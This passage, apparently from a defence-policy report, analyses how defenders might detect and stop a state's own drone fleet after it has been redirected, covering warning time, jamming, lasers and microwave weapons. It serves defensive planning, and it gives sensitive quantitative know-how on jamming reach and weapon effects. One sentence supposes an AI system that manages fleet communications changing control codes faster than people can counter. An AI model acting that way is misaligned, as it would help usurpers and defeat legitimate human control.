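Defenders sometimes shoot down friendly crewed fighters by mistake, even though these usually carry better identification equipment than small drones. According to Bolt Flight, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado in 2003, during the Iraq War. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American aircraft carrier and narrowly missed another. A Navy investigation found that the incident was entirely avoidable and that its causes included rushed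 training and failed equipment (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*).

The most useful comparison comes from Kuwait during the 2026 war with Iran. On March 1, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. Radar did not detect it and no alarm sounded, according to the Army report described in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The next morning, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says the shootdowns happened during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

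An early report in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, suggested that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the US F-15Es. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their identification systems on. The magazine described the Kuwaiti forces as on edge after a deadly strike the day before.

Within about a day, defenders in one small country missed an enemy drone and destroyed three friendly aircraft. Making crews quicker to fire reduces the risk of missing an enemy but increases the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft. The cases also suggest that friendly status would not fully protect a redirected drone, because frightened crews sometimes fire at friendly aircraft. But those crews were at war and expected an attack. A crew at home in peacetime would have much less reason to doubt a symbol marking a drone as friendly.

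### How much warning there would be

The warning time *t* is the distance *d* at which defenders first see the drone, divided by its speed *v*:

*t = d / v*

A drone seen 6 miles away and flying at 100 miles an hour arrives in 216 seconds. One launched a mile away and flying at 60 miles an hour arrives in 60 seconds. If the radar needs 10 seconds to form a track and the weapon needs 20 to stop the drone, the crew has 186 seconds to identify the first drone and get permission to fire, and 30 seconds for the second.

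The shorter time is more realistic for a redirected fleet because militaries store many of their drones at or near the sites they would have to defend.

Even 60 seconds may overstate the warning time for a drone that the crew believes is friendly, because useful warning starts only when the drone does something wrong. Suppose a patrol drone has flown an approved route past a ministry every day for a month, then turns toward the building from half a mile away. At 60 miles an hour, it would reach the building in 30 seconds, and better radar would not give the crew more time.

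These calculations also assume that a sensor is in the right place. Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard is deputy commander of U.S. Northern Command, which defends American territory, and also holds a senior post in the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The 256 Today article *We are ill-equipped* reports that, at a missile-defense symposium in Alabama on August 13, 2026, he answered "No" when asked whether NORAD had the sensors, authority and decision-making speed to respond to a swarm of cheap drones launched from inside or near the country's borders.

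*U.S. Not Prepared To Handle Drone Attack From Inside Homeland* (Altman, 2026) cites Jarrard, who called detection the biggest issue. "We don't have the sensors," he said, adding that some places might have none at all. Northern Command can send portable counter-drone kits to bases that request them, but Altman points out that without advance intelligence, the kits would arrive after a surprise attack.

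A redirected American fleet, which Jarrard was not discussing, would be easier to watch in one respect, because the military knows where it stores its own drones. A camera facing each depot or launch box could show within seconds that drones were taking off, at far less cost than covering the whole country with radar. The footage would have to reach someone who knew whether a launch was due, and the cameras would not help with drones that the attackers had already moved elsewhere.

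### Judging drones by what they do

A redirected drone's behavior might expose it when its credentials can't. Software could raise an alarm when any drone, even one with valid credentials, leaves its route, heads for a protected building or enters airspace without permission. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that flying without a transponder signal doesn't justify an attack unless the aircraft also shows hostile intent. Defenders could apply the same principle to a drone with a valid code and treat it as hostile once it showed such intent.

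The main objection is that drones often behave oddly for innocent reasons, including wind, lost radio links, failing batteries and pilot error. If a base flies 1,000 drones a day and 1 percent of those flights look suspicious, its guards get 10 alarms a day. If a real redirection happens once in ten years, they get about 36,500 false alarms for each real one. Firing at every alarm would destroy 10 of the base's own drones a day, but guards who checked each alarm first would soon expect it to be false.

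Several alarms at once are much more informative than one. If 100 drones are in the air and each has an independent 1 percent chance of straying, the chance that 10 or more stray at the same time is less than one in ten million. In practice the chances are not independent, since a storm, a navigation failure or a faulty software update could send many drones off course together. A mass alarm shows that something is wrong with the fleet, but not that somebody has redirected it. That may be enough to justify grounding the fleet, since armed drones flying off course over a town are dangerous whatever the cause.

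Closing the airspace around the most important buildings to all drones would avoid many of the false alarms. Guards would not have to work out whose drone had entered, and they would treat it as a threat even if it had valid credentials. The size of the zone is hard to choose. At 60 miles an hour, a drone crosses a half-mile zone in 30 seconds and a two-mile zone in two minutes. But the larger zone covers 16 times the area, so it would shut out many more police, medical and delivery drones. A closed zone is also impractical at a drone base, where every takeoff would break the rule.

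### After the first strike

Defenders can recognize the threat much more easily once a friendly drone has attacked something. Commanders who understand what has happened can tell loyal units to ground their drones and order crews to treat any drone still flying as hostile. The defenders would then lose the use of their own surveillance drones, and probably their interceptor drones too, unless crews could tell them apart from the attackers. Helicopters and other crewed aircraft would be at greater risk, as the shootdowns in Kuwait suggest.

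The new order helps more when the drones' arrivals are spread out. In the small case, 500 drones launch within an hour. If they arrive at an even rate over the hour and the order reaches crews 15 minutes after the first strike, about 125 will have arrived while crews still regarded them as friendly, and the other 375 will face an alerted defense. If all 500 arrive in the same minute, the order comes too late to stop any of them.

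Long-range drones give commanders more time. At 100 miles an hour, a drone takes two hours to fly 200 miles, so a warning from the first city attacked could reach other cities well before the drones do. Commanders might still lose part of that time considering more familiar explanations, such as an accident or an enemy flying the same model.

The order to treat the drones as hostile may also never come, because in a coup the people with authority to give it may be the ones who sent the drones. Crews who hear explosions while their screens still show the drones as friendly would then have to decide for themselves whether the drones are a threat.

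## Judging what jamming can still do

A crew that hesitates to shoot at a friendly drone may be more willing to jam it, because jamming rarely destroys a drone that turns out to be still under the state's control. Jamming also suits a large attack, because one jammer affects every drone in range that is receiving on the jammed frequency, whereas a missile stops only one. The jammer also needs only electricity. How much jamming helps depends on what the drones were using the signal for.

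### How jammers and spoofers work

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies of a drone's radio link so that the drone can't pick out the pilot's commands. In the base defense that the Congressional Budget Office priced, the same radios find the link's frequency and then jam it.

Satellite navigation is easier to jam because its signals are faint. They arrive from about 20,000 kilometers away with a power of roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. Noise from a one-watt transmitter 10 kilometers away, with nothing in between, would be more than 10,000 times stronger. Good receivers can pick out the signal through a lot of noise, but not an unlimited amount. Spoofing sends false satellite signals instead of noise, so the drone miscalculates its position and steers the wrong way. Military receivers can use an encrypted signal that outsiders can jam but can't forge.

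Other systems take over the drone's link by imitating the operator's transmitter and sending a command to land or go elsewhere. This may work on a simple commercial drone, but one that checks every command against a secret code will reject it unless the defender has the code.

### How a jammer's advantage falls with distance

A jammer works if its noise is strong enough, compared with the operator's signal, when both reach the drone. Radio power spreads out as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. In free space, the jamming-to-signal ratio is:

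*J/S = (Pj × Gj × Rj × ds²) / (Ps × Gs × Rs × dj²)*

- *J* and *S* are the power of the noise and of the operator's signal at the drone's receiver.
- *Pj* and *Ps* are the power that the jammer and the operator transmit.
- *Gj* and *Gs* are the gains of their antennas toward the drone. Gain measures how strongly an antenna favors a direction.
- *Rj* and *Rs* are the gains of the drone's own antenna toward the jammer and toward the operator.
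- *dj* and *ds* are the distances from the drone to the jammer and to the operator.

The formula assumes that all the noise falls in the channel the drone is using and that nothing blocks either path.

Suppose a jammer transmits at 20 watts and the operator's transmitter, 4 kilometers from the drone, transmits at 1 watt. If all the antennas work equally well in every direction, their gains cancel, and the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the drone is 20 × (4/*dj*)², where *dj* is the jammer's distance from the drone in kilometers.

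| Distance from jammer to drone (km) | Noise as a multiple of the signal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 320 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.25 |

If the link fails once the noise is 10 times as strong as the signal, this jammer reaches about 5.7 kilometers. Doubling that reach would take four times the power.

The operator's distance from the drone matters just as much. If the operator is only 500 meters away from it, the jammer's reach shrinks to about 700 meters. An enemy pilot usually sits miles away, so as the drone nears the base, its link gets weaker and the jammer's noise gets stronger. People who redirect a fleet may be inside the base or in the next street, which removes much of the jammer's advantage.

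Buildings and trees make radio signals, including jamming, weaken faster with distance. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (Lourenço and Grilo, 2025) simulates radio links whose signal strength falls with distance to the power of 2.7. At that rate, doubling a jammer's distance cuts its noise to less than a sixth, compared with a quarter in free space.

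Many military links also hop between frequencies in a secret order. If the drone in the example hops among 100 channels and the jammer's operator doesn't know the order, the jammer has to spread its 20 watts over all of them. That leaves 0.2 watts per channel, and the jammer's reach drops from 5.7 kilometers to less than 600 meters.

### What drones do when the signal goes

Jamming works best against a drone that needs a pilot throughout its flight. If the drone hovers or flies off when the link fails, the Congressional Budget Office counts that as a success for a base, because the drone no longer threatens it. That result is less satisfactory for a city, where a drone hovering over a street is still armed and comes down on whatever is underneath when its battery runs out. The jammer also has to act early. If software can hold the drone on a target the pilot has picked, cutting the link in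 the last few hundred meters may not save the target.

Lourenço and Grilo warn that one broken link between drones can spread into a loss of communication across the whole swarm, and that the drones may then fly in disorder or collide. They propose giving each drone an antenna that receives almost nothing from one direction, which the drone points at the jammer. This pushes *Rj* in the formula above toward zero. Their simulated swarm of four drones kept its links, but this is weak evidence about thousands of drones facing jammers on several sides.

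A swarm may also remain dangerous after losing its links. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian jammer maker Kvertus, writes in Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones* that some downed Shaheds carried cameras and modems that pass data from one drone to the next and back to the operator. Russia has used such chains to hit moving trains. If a jammer breaks the chain, the operator can no longer chase a train, but a Shahed with the coordinates of a power station can still fly there. A redirected fleet attacking government buildings would need little coordination once it was in the air, though without any coordination, several drones might hit the same building and leave other buildings untouched.

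Drones that steer by satellite can switch to inertial sensors, which estimate position by measuring the drone's own movement, but the error grows as the drone flies. If the error is 2 percent of the distance flown since the signal disappeared, jamming over the last 5 kilometers moves the impact by 100 meters, which may not be enough to make the drone miss a large ministry building. Jamming over the last 50 kilometers moves the impact by a kilometer, which would save the ministry, but in a capital the drone would probably hit something else.

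Some drones need no radio signal. They may navigate by comparing the ground with stored images and find the target with their own software. Partly for this reason, *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) chooses interceptor drones over jamming. Filimonov says mass-produced drones able to find and strike targets without an operator did not appear in 2025, although tests were under way.

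This ordering limits jamming as a defense against a redirected fleet, because jamming works best on drones that need a pilot, and those are the hardest to redirect in large numbers. Software that replaces the pilot makes a fleet both easier to redirect and harder to jam.

### What the fiber-optic winner shows

A drone can also keep its human pilot without using radio. It trails a thin fiber-optic cable that carries commands one way and video the other, so there is no radio link to jam.

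According to Tech Times, a drone of this kind, Skycutter's Shrike 10 Fiber, won the first Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100. The radio-controlled Neros Archer came second with 87.5. The Shrike's cable is up to 20 kilometers long. The drone costs about $1,500, roughly twice the price of an ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone.

Tech Times attributes the result to jamming, which it says made the radio-controlled drones lose control. That may be right, but program officials told the Senate that later phases would test drones against defenders who block communications, which suggests that the first phase involved less jamming. Travis Metz, who was managing the program, also called the scores a snapshot of how the invited companies performed on particular missions. The result is good evidence that soldiers can learn to fly a fiber-optic drone well in two hours, but weaker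 evidence of how much jamming contributed to the gap.

It is also unclear how far fiber has displaced radio in combat. Norsk Luftvern's *Soft Kill* (2026) calls fiber-optic drones the dominant FPV type on the Ukrainian front. Filimonov says they did not replace radio-controlled drones in 2025, because the cable adds cost and weight, snags on obstacles and makes it hard to maneuver among buildings. He sells jammers and so has an interest in saying this, but the drawbacks are real and would be worst in a city.

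A cable also limits what a central controller can do. Each drone in the air needs its own ground station within 20 kilometers. An attack with 10,000 fiber-optic drones would need thousands of stations, with either a pilot at each one or a network connecting them to the central controller. Loyal forces could cut that network even though they couldn't jam the cables.

### How often jamming works in Ukraine

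The highest figure comes from Maksym Skoretskyi, who oversees jamming as head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces. He claims in Censor.NET's *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems* that Ukrainian systems neutralize over half of Russia's aerial targets. He doesn't say how he counts them or how many were cheap decoys.

Ukraine's weekly totals suggest a lower share for long-range drones. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Russia launched more than 1,900 between November 22 and 28, 2026, and that nearly 1,600 failed to reach their targets. The second figure combines drones that defenders shot down with drones that they jammed, and it includes 871 jet-powered Shaheds that the military says it destroyed. If "destroyed" means shot down, jamming stopped at most the remaining 730 or so, or 38 percent of all the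 drones launched. The true share must be lower, since guns and interceptors also brought down some of those 730.

The two figures may not conflict. Skoretskyi's figure may include small drones at the front, which depend more on a pilot's radio link, or he may be describing an earlier period. Either way, jamming is still useful after almost five years of countermeasures, though both sides have had to keep adapting. Filimonov reports that Russia keeps changing its frequencies and control software, and that jammers that only broadcast noise are quickly losing range.

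Ukraine's jammers improved over thousands of nights of attacks. A state's own fleet, if redirected against it, might attack only once, so the defenders' equipment would have to work against that model of drone on the first night.

### Does the state's inside knowledge help?

A state should already know the frequencies and codes its own drones use, whereas it has to work out an enemy's from captured wreckage. It also knows where each of its models goes when it loses its link, and it can test jammers on those drones in peacetime.

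In the earlier example, a jammer without the hopping order reached less than 600 meters. If it had the order and could follow it, it could put all 20 watts into the right channel and reach 5.7 kilometers again. It would also disturb fewer civilian radios, since it would leave the other 99 channels alone. A defender with the right codes might not need to jam at all, because it could order the drones to land.

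But the military bought the fleet to survive jamming by an opponent who studies it closely. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires them to work against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. It also requires protection against tampering and interference by unauthorized people. A drone that meets these requirements should also resist loyal defenders whose codes no longer work.

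An attacker who can send the drones valid orders already has the current codes and may be able to replace them, which would leave loyal forces with only the old ones. Loyal forces would still know the drones' antennas and approximate radio band, because new software can't give a radio a different antenna or make it work far outside the band it was built for. But without the hopping order, they would know little more than a well-informed enemy.

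How much of the advantage remains therefore depends on the attacker. An outside intruder with stolen access to one control station may not be able to change the codes for the whole fleet, and the lawful command can still use everything it knows. Senior officers running a coup know what the state knows and may be able to keep that knowledge from everyone else. An AI system that manages the fleet's communications might change the codes faster than people could distribute new jammer settings.

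Even in the intruder's case, someone has to get the knowledge to the jammers beforehand. Militaries keep their hopping orders and control codes secret, even from most of their own units, and normally plan their jamming to avoid friendly frequencies. A jammer crew at a ministry may therefore have detailed settings for Russian and Chinese drones and none for American ones. Loading the American settings into hundreds of jammers would fix this, but would also give an enemy hundreds of places to steal them from.

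### Cutting off a central controller

Jamming is most likely to work against a fleet that takes its orders from one place. In the national case, an attacker would have to send the launch order to 100,000 drones stored near 1,000 sites, probably through satellites, mobile networks or military cables. If defenders broke that connection before the order went out, they could keep every drone in its box and wouldn't have to detect any in flight.

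They might not need jammers either. In October 2026, Ukrainian units found that Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service, was disconnecting terminals moving faster than about 160 kilometers an hour. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) reports that fast drones could still fly but lost contact with their operators. Some units also had interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at lower speeds and canceled missions. No jammer near the front could have affected so many drones over so large an area.

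The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that Ukraine's interception rate against jet-powered drones fell only from 77 percent to about 74 percent while the limit lasted, according to Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026). But the limit lasted under two weeks, and fighter aircraft could do some of the intercepting, so the small drop doesn't show that interceptor drones work well without a link. Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russia did not rely on Starlink, according to presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov.

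The episode also suggests that a fleet could stay connected by switching networks. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes an analyst who says that drones that lost Starlink near the Russian border switched to other links, including Russian mobile networks. A redirected fleet at home could use its own country's mobile network in the same way. To isolate it, loyal officials might have to shut down both that network and the satellite service.

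Drones already in the air are a harder problem because their orders are stored on board. What they do next depends mainly on how their owner set them up. A drone that has a target loaded and is set to continue will attack. One that has no target and is set to return will fly back to its depot, where the attacker may be able to launch it again unless loyal soldiers hold the site.

Armies have good reasons to choose the second setting. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett argues that drones should carry a version of the commander's intent so they can keep doing useful work when an enemy jams them. In his example, reconnaissance drones lose their link, search a list of areas for enemy equipment, and then fly back toward their operator until they regain contact. He says no single military drone yet combines the necessary abilities. If one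 did, a short burst of jamming would only delay a redirected fleet.

American policy requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from choosing new targets when they lose communications. These rules protect people better from a malfunction than from a usurper, because a usurper who sets the target, time and area can order a drone to attack a parliament within those limits.

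Some of the limits are also easy to remove. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that certain weapons can already operate fully autonomously and only doctrine and policy keep them in a more restricted mode. An attacker with command of the fleet could presumably change the mode before launch.

A stricter design would make each drone land unless it received a fresh authorization every few minutes from an office outside the fleet's chain of command. Jamming would then stop every drone that hadn't already reached its target. But an enemy's jammers would stop them too, so no army would want this setting at the front. It is more practical for drones stored at home in peacetime, provided that the people who could redirect the drones can't also turn the setting off.

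### What jamming would cost the defenders

Loyal and redirected drones of the same model use the same radios, so jamming the redirected drones also jams the loyal ones, including any interceptors that loyal crews steer by radio. Defenders could keep a separate band for their interceptors, but they would have to plan for that when buying them.

Jamming also reveals the jammer's position. Russia has begun using a system that can disrupt Starlink over about 20 square kilometers, according to Lebanon24's *بحليب مزّيف وأجهزة أخرى*, an account of a Reuters report. Elon Musk's claim that Starlink "cannot be jammed" is therefore too strong, but Ukraine had spotted only about ten of these jammers and made them priority targets. One regiment helped to destroy two, one of them hours after it was found. Covering the District of Columbia would take about nine such jammers if their coverage didn't overlap,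 and a redirected fleet might attack them first. Private owners couldn't lawfully fill the gaps, since the United States bans them from using jammers.

Civilians would bear much of the harm from jamming. Mutzari and colleagues point out that it can disrupt mobile phones. Jamming satellite navigation also affects aircraft, ambulances, and phone networks that take their timing from the satellites. A jammer that blocks navigation signals within 10 kilometers covers more than 300 square kilometers, nearly twice the area of the District of Columbia.

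Jamming is worth the loss of phones and radios during a short attack that has already begun. If 500 radio-controlled drones are heading for a government district, an hour without phones will probably kill far fewer people than the drones would. The case for jamming is much weaker when officials suspect a plot but no drone has taken off. They may have to keep the jammers on for days, and during that time people can't receive warnings and loyal officers can't easily reach one another. This would add to the confusion in the capital, and confusion has helped small forces win coups before.

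## Judging lasers and high-power microwaves

Lasers and high-power microwaves avoid jamming's main weakness because they damage the drone itself, so they work even on drones that fly without a radio link. Those drones are the easiest to redirect in large numbers. Like jammers, these weapons need only electricity to keep operating. However, a laser has to burn drones one at a time, and a microwave weapon can disable many at once but only at short range.

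### How a laser destroys a drone

A laser weapon heats one spot on a drone until something important fails, such as a wing, a motor or the battery. Engineers call the time this takes the dwell time. A simple energy balance gives:

*t = (F × A) / (P × T × a)*

- *t* is the dwell time in seconds.
- *F* is the energy that each square centimeter must absorb before the part fails.
- *A* is the area of the spot in square centimeters.
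- *P* is the power of the laser.
- *T* is the fraction of the beam that gets through the air.
- *a* is the fraction of the arriving light that the surface absorbs.

Suppose a 30-kilowatt laser fires at a drone 2 miles away. Half the light gets through the air and the drone absorbs half of that, so 7.5 kilowatts heat its surface. If the spot is 10 centimeters wide, each square centimeter absorbs about 95 watts. A part that fails after absorbing 1,000 joules per square centimeter, roughly enough to melt 4 millimeters of aluminum, lasts about 10 seconds.

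The beam spreads as it travels, so the spot's area grows roughly with the square of the distance. At 1 mile, the same laser makes a spot 5 centimeters wide and burns through in less than 3 seconds. The laser also has to keep the spot on the same part of a moving drone. At 2 miles, an aiming error of a thousandth of a degree shifts the spot by more than half its width.

The Congressional Budget Office gives laser dwell times of tens of seconds. Defense News reports that, according to Kord officials, a truck-mounted version of the company's Firefly laser typically needs a few seconds to bring down a small drone. Kord is describing its own product, but both figures could be right, because a small quadcopter nearby fails much sooner than a large drone at the edge of the laser's range.

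Bad weather can greatly reduce a laser's range. If mist removes half the beam every half mile, only a sixteenth of the light gets through 2 miles of air, and the 10-second burn takes more than 80 seconds. The crew would have to wait until the drone was about a mile away, where the burn would take around 5 seconds. Buildings block the beam completely.

### How many drones one laser can stop

If a group of drones flies toward a laser, the number it can destroy before they arrive is:

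*kills = reach / (speed × time per drone)*

The time per drone includes the dwell time and the time to aim at the next drone. A reach of 2 miles is fairly generous. Boeing said in 2024 that its Compact Laser Weapon System, which is less powerful, had defeated nearly 500 drones in tests at up to 2.5 kilometers (1.6 miles). Drones flying at 100 miles an hour cover 2 miles in 72 seconds. The table shows how many drones one laser can stop in that time, and how many lasers it would take to stop the 500 drones in the small case.

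| Seconds per drone | Kills per laser in 72 seconds | Lasers needed if all 500 arrive together | Lasers needed if arrivals are even over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 21 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 72 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 250 | 5 |

The timing of the attack matters more than the quality of the laser. If 500 drones arrive evenly over an hour, one comes every 7.2 seconds, and a couple of lasers could keep up if they didn't overheat. But an attacker who can launch 500 drones in an hour can probably time the launches so that many arrive together. The table also assumes clear weather, a clear view in every direction and no two lasers firing at the same drone.

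The formula is too pessimistic in using the same dwell time at every distance. If the dwell time starts at 10 seconds and falls with the square of the distance, and re-aiming takes 2 seconds, the laser destroys about 17 drones instead of 6, still a small share of the 500. Nearly half of those kills come in the last half mile, where a burning drone may still crash into the target.

A laser can destroy fewer drones when they launch nearby. If they take off half a mile away, the laser has 18 seconds, enough for one kill at 10 seconds each. In the earlier example, where a drone flying at 60 miles an hour stays hidden behind a building until it is about 3,600 feet away, the laser has time for four kills.

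More powerful lasers would help up to a point. The Pentagon's Joint Laser Weapon System will start at about 150 kilowatts and later reach 300 to 500, according to DefenseScoop. Five times the power would cut the 10-second dwell to 2 seconds. With another 2 seconds to re-aim between drones, the laser could destroy 18 drones in 72 seconds. Doubling that power would raise the total only to 24, because the laser would spend most of its time re-aiming.

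### How microwaves disable many drones at once

A high-power microwave weapon sends out short, intense pulses of radio energy, which create unwanted voltages in a drone's wires and circuits. A weak pulse may only make the flight computer restart, but that can crash a quadcopter, which can't glide. A stronger pulse burns out components. Unlike a jammer, the weapon doesn't have to match the frequency on which the drone receives commands.

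The pulse weakens as it spreads out. In free space, the field strength *E*, in volts per meter, is:

*E = √(30 × P × G) / r*

Here *P* is the peak power in watts, *G* is the antenna's gain and *r* is the distance in meters. A weapon with a peak power of 10 million watts and a gain of 1,000 produces about 5,500 volts per meter at 100 meters and 550 at a kilometer. The energy reaching the drone falls with the square of the distance, as a jammer's noise does, so a drone ten times farther away receives a hundredth as much.

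Shielding a drone's electronics has the same effect as moving the drone farther from a microwave weapon. If a conductive layer cuts the field to a tenth, the electronics of a drone 100 meters away receive the same field as those of an unshielded drone a kilometer away. Real shields are weaker where they have openings for antennas, motor cables and cameras.

*Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements* (Khalil, Wang and Choi, 2025) simulates a microwave weapon that fires 1,000 pulses a second. Each pulse has at least a 40 percent chance of disabling a vulnerable drone, so the weapon is more than 99 percent likely to disable it within a tenth of a second. Hardening the drone to withstand ten times as much energy lowers the chance to about 0.02 percent per pulse and about 20 percent over a full second.

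These figures are useful for comparison but don't predict how a particular drone will fare. Khalil and colleagues took their thresholds from a range of published values and did not measure any drones themselves. The calculation also treats each pulse as having an independent chance of success, but a drone that survives the first hundred pulses because of its shielding will probably survive the next hundred too.

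A high-power microwave weapon's main advantage over a laser is its wider beam. The modeled antenna's beam is almost 5 degrees wide, or about 84 meters across at a kilometer, compared with a few centimeters for a laser. The weapon is therefore limited by the number of directions drones arrive from, not the number of drones.

If the weapon reaches 1 kilometer, a drone flying toward it at 100 miles an hour is within range for about 22 seconds. A 5-degree beam has to be pointed in about 75 directions to cover the whole horizon. At a tenth of a second each, a full sweep takes less than 8 seconds. One weapon might therefore stop all 500 unshielded drones in the small case, if its antenna could turn fast enough. If the drones were hardened and each direction took 10 seconds, the weapon could cover only two directions before they arrived.

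Weather affects a high-power microwave weapon much less than it affects a laser. In the model, distance has by far the largest effect, while rain and small aiming errors make comparatively little difference. But the model assumes an unobstructed path, which a weapon in a city street would rarely have.

### The British RapidDestroyer trials

*British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms* describes a trial of RapidDestroyer, a radio-wave weapon, at the Manorbier air defense range in West Wales. Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), the British military's buying organization, wrote the account and ran the project with the government's defense laboratory. A group of companies led by Thales UK built the weapon. In one engagement, soldiers from 106 Regiment Royal Artillery brought down two swarms. Across all the trials, the weapon disabled more than 100 drones, at a claimed range of up to 1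 kilometer.

TNW's *UK unleashes drone-zapping microwave weapon amid defence tech drive* (2025) reports that each swarm had eight drones, though TWZ, a defense news site, says the ministry did not disclose the number. Two swarms of that size would be a small attack. The total of more than 100 drones disabled doesn't give a success rate, because it doesn't include those the weapon fired at but failed to disable. A soldier who used the weapon said it would be a great asset to air defense if its range and power improved.

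Thales tested an upgraded version of RapidDestroyer with the component maker Teledyne e2v at Pershore, Worcestershire, in April 2026. Its larger antenna concentrated more energy on the target, and Thales reports that it defeated each of 80 drones almost immediately. Barton (2026), in *Thales tests RapidDestroyer radio frequency weapon against quadcopters*, reports that the drones were 1-kilogram quadcopters, that the weapon attacked them one at a time and that Thales did not test it against a swarm. The trial is good evidence that the weapon works consistently on light quadcopters, but not that it works on larger drones or against mass attacks. The British military has not bought the system.

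### The Leonidas demonstration

The demonstration with the most drones took place at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on August 26, 2025, and was run by Epirus, an American company. According to Epirus (2025), its Leonidas weapon disabled all 61 drones that the company flew across five scenarios.

1. Two groups of three drones approached from opposite directions, and the weapon disabled one group and then the other.
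2. Two drones flew close together. A member of the audience chose one, which the weapon disabled without affecting the other.
3. The weapon dropped a single drone into a chosen safe area.
4. It disabled three drones at different distances simultaneously.
5. It disabled a swarm of 49 drones, of two types, with one pulse.

Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) is an independent account of the last scenario, as Axios had the only journalist there. Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025) says the 49 drones were small quadcopters similar to commercial ones.

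Officials from the Pentagon and nine allied countries watched, but the company chose the drones and the scenarios. It says it arranged the event to suit the audience's view and the site's limits on range. It does not say how far away the drones were, which is a serious gap for a weapon that weakens so quickly with distance. One pulse can catch 49 drones only if they fly close enough together to fit in the beam, and a real attacker could avoid this by sending them from several sides.

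Epirus used a first-generation weapon from 2022 in the demonstration. It expects the 2025 version to have more than double the range, but the demonstration did not test that forecast. If the range doubles and nothing else changes, the exposure time also doubles, from 22 seconds to 45 in the earlier example.

Earlier military tests were smaller and had more mixed results. Defense News' *Pentagon tests high-power microwave systems against drones* (2022) describes three weeks of trials at Yuma, Arizona, which pitted three companies' weapons against one or two drones at a time, from Groups 1 to 3. Epirus's weapon matched the range of equipment already in use. Raytheon's had a shorter range, and Leonardo DRS's arrived without an antenna, so testers could only measure its power. In an older Air Force experiment at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, lasers and a microwave weapon brought down about 80 drones,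 facing up to 20 at a time. The official in charge said the Air Force wasn't ready to take on 100 or 1,000, according to Defense-Aerospace.

No published trial comes close to the small case of 500 drones. Going from 49 drones to 500 may be easy if they bunch together and have no shielding, but nobody has shown it.

### Where fielding stands

In July 2026, the Congressional Budget Office described lasers and high-power microwaves as still in development, but noted that Israel had recently announced an operational system. Two months later, the U.S. Army placed a $464.8 million production order for AeroVironment's 30-kilowatt LOCUST X3 laser. The company called this the first production contract for directed energy in American history (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*).

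Keller (2026), in *US Military Awards First-Ever Laser Weapon Production Contract*, reports that the order will provide only 26 lasers over five years. That is almost $18 million each, including whatever spares and support the contract covers. If the Army put all 26 around one government district and each destroyed seven drones, they would stop 182 of the 500 in a simultaneous attack. The national case has about 1,000 targets, so with one laser per target, about 974 would have none.

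An earlier attempt went badly enough to justify some caution about the new order. In February 2024, the Army sent four vehicles with prototype lasers overseas. It had brought all four back by November, and it demilitarized them after a live-fire exercise in June 2025, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

American lasers have since destroyed real drones, though only a few at a time. *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) reports that troops near the Mexican border used a laser in August 2026 against three drones that they linked to cartels. This incident and the shooting down of a friendly drone near Fort Hancock are better evidence than a staged test that a laser crew can find and destroy a drone in ordinary service, but they do not show how the crew would cope with dozens.

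In October 2026 the Pentagon chose four systems for a one-year trial at American bases. Three are lasers: AeroVironment's LOCUST, Kord's Firefly and Boeing's Compact Laser Weapon System. The fourth is Leonidas. The Department of War's *Site Selections Announced for Directed-Energy Counter-Drone Program* had named five bases in May: Fort Huachuca in Arizona, Fort Bliss in Texas, Naval Base Kitsap in Washington State, Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota and Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri.

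In August, Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, gave a different list of four bases that included Joint Base Lewis-McChord but not Kitsap or Fort Huachuca. Military Times' *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (2026) reports that the task force did not confirm whether all five original sites were still in the program. The Pentagon also has not said how many weapons each base will get. None of the bases is in Washington, D.C., so the program will do little to protect the capital in the near future.

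The trial should produce evidence that demonstrations can't. Ross told reporters that both kinds of weapon had proved able to defeat a drone, but that the military still had to learn how to use them on a working base. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push* reports that service members will run and repair the weapons without relying on company staff, and will record how much power, money and maintenance the weapons need.

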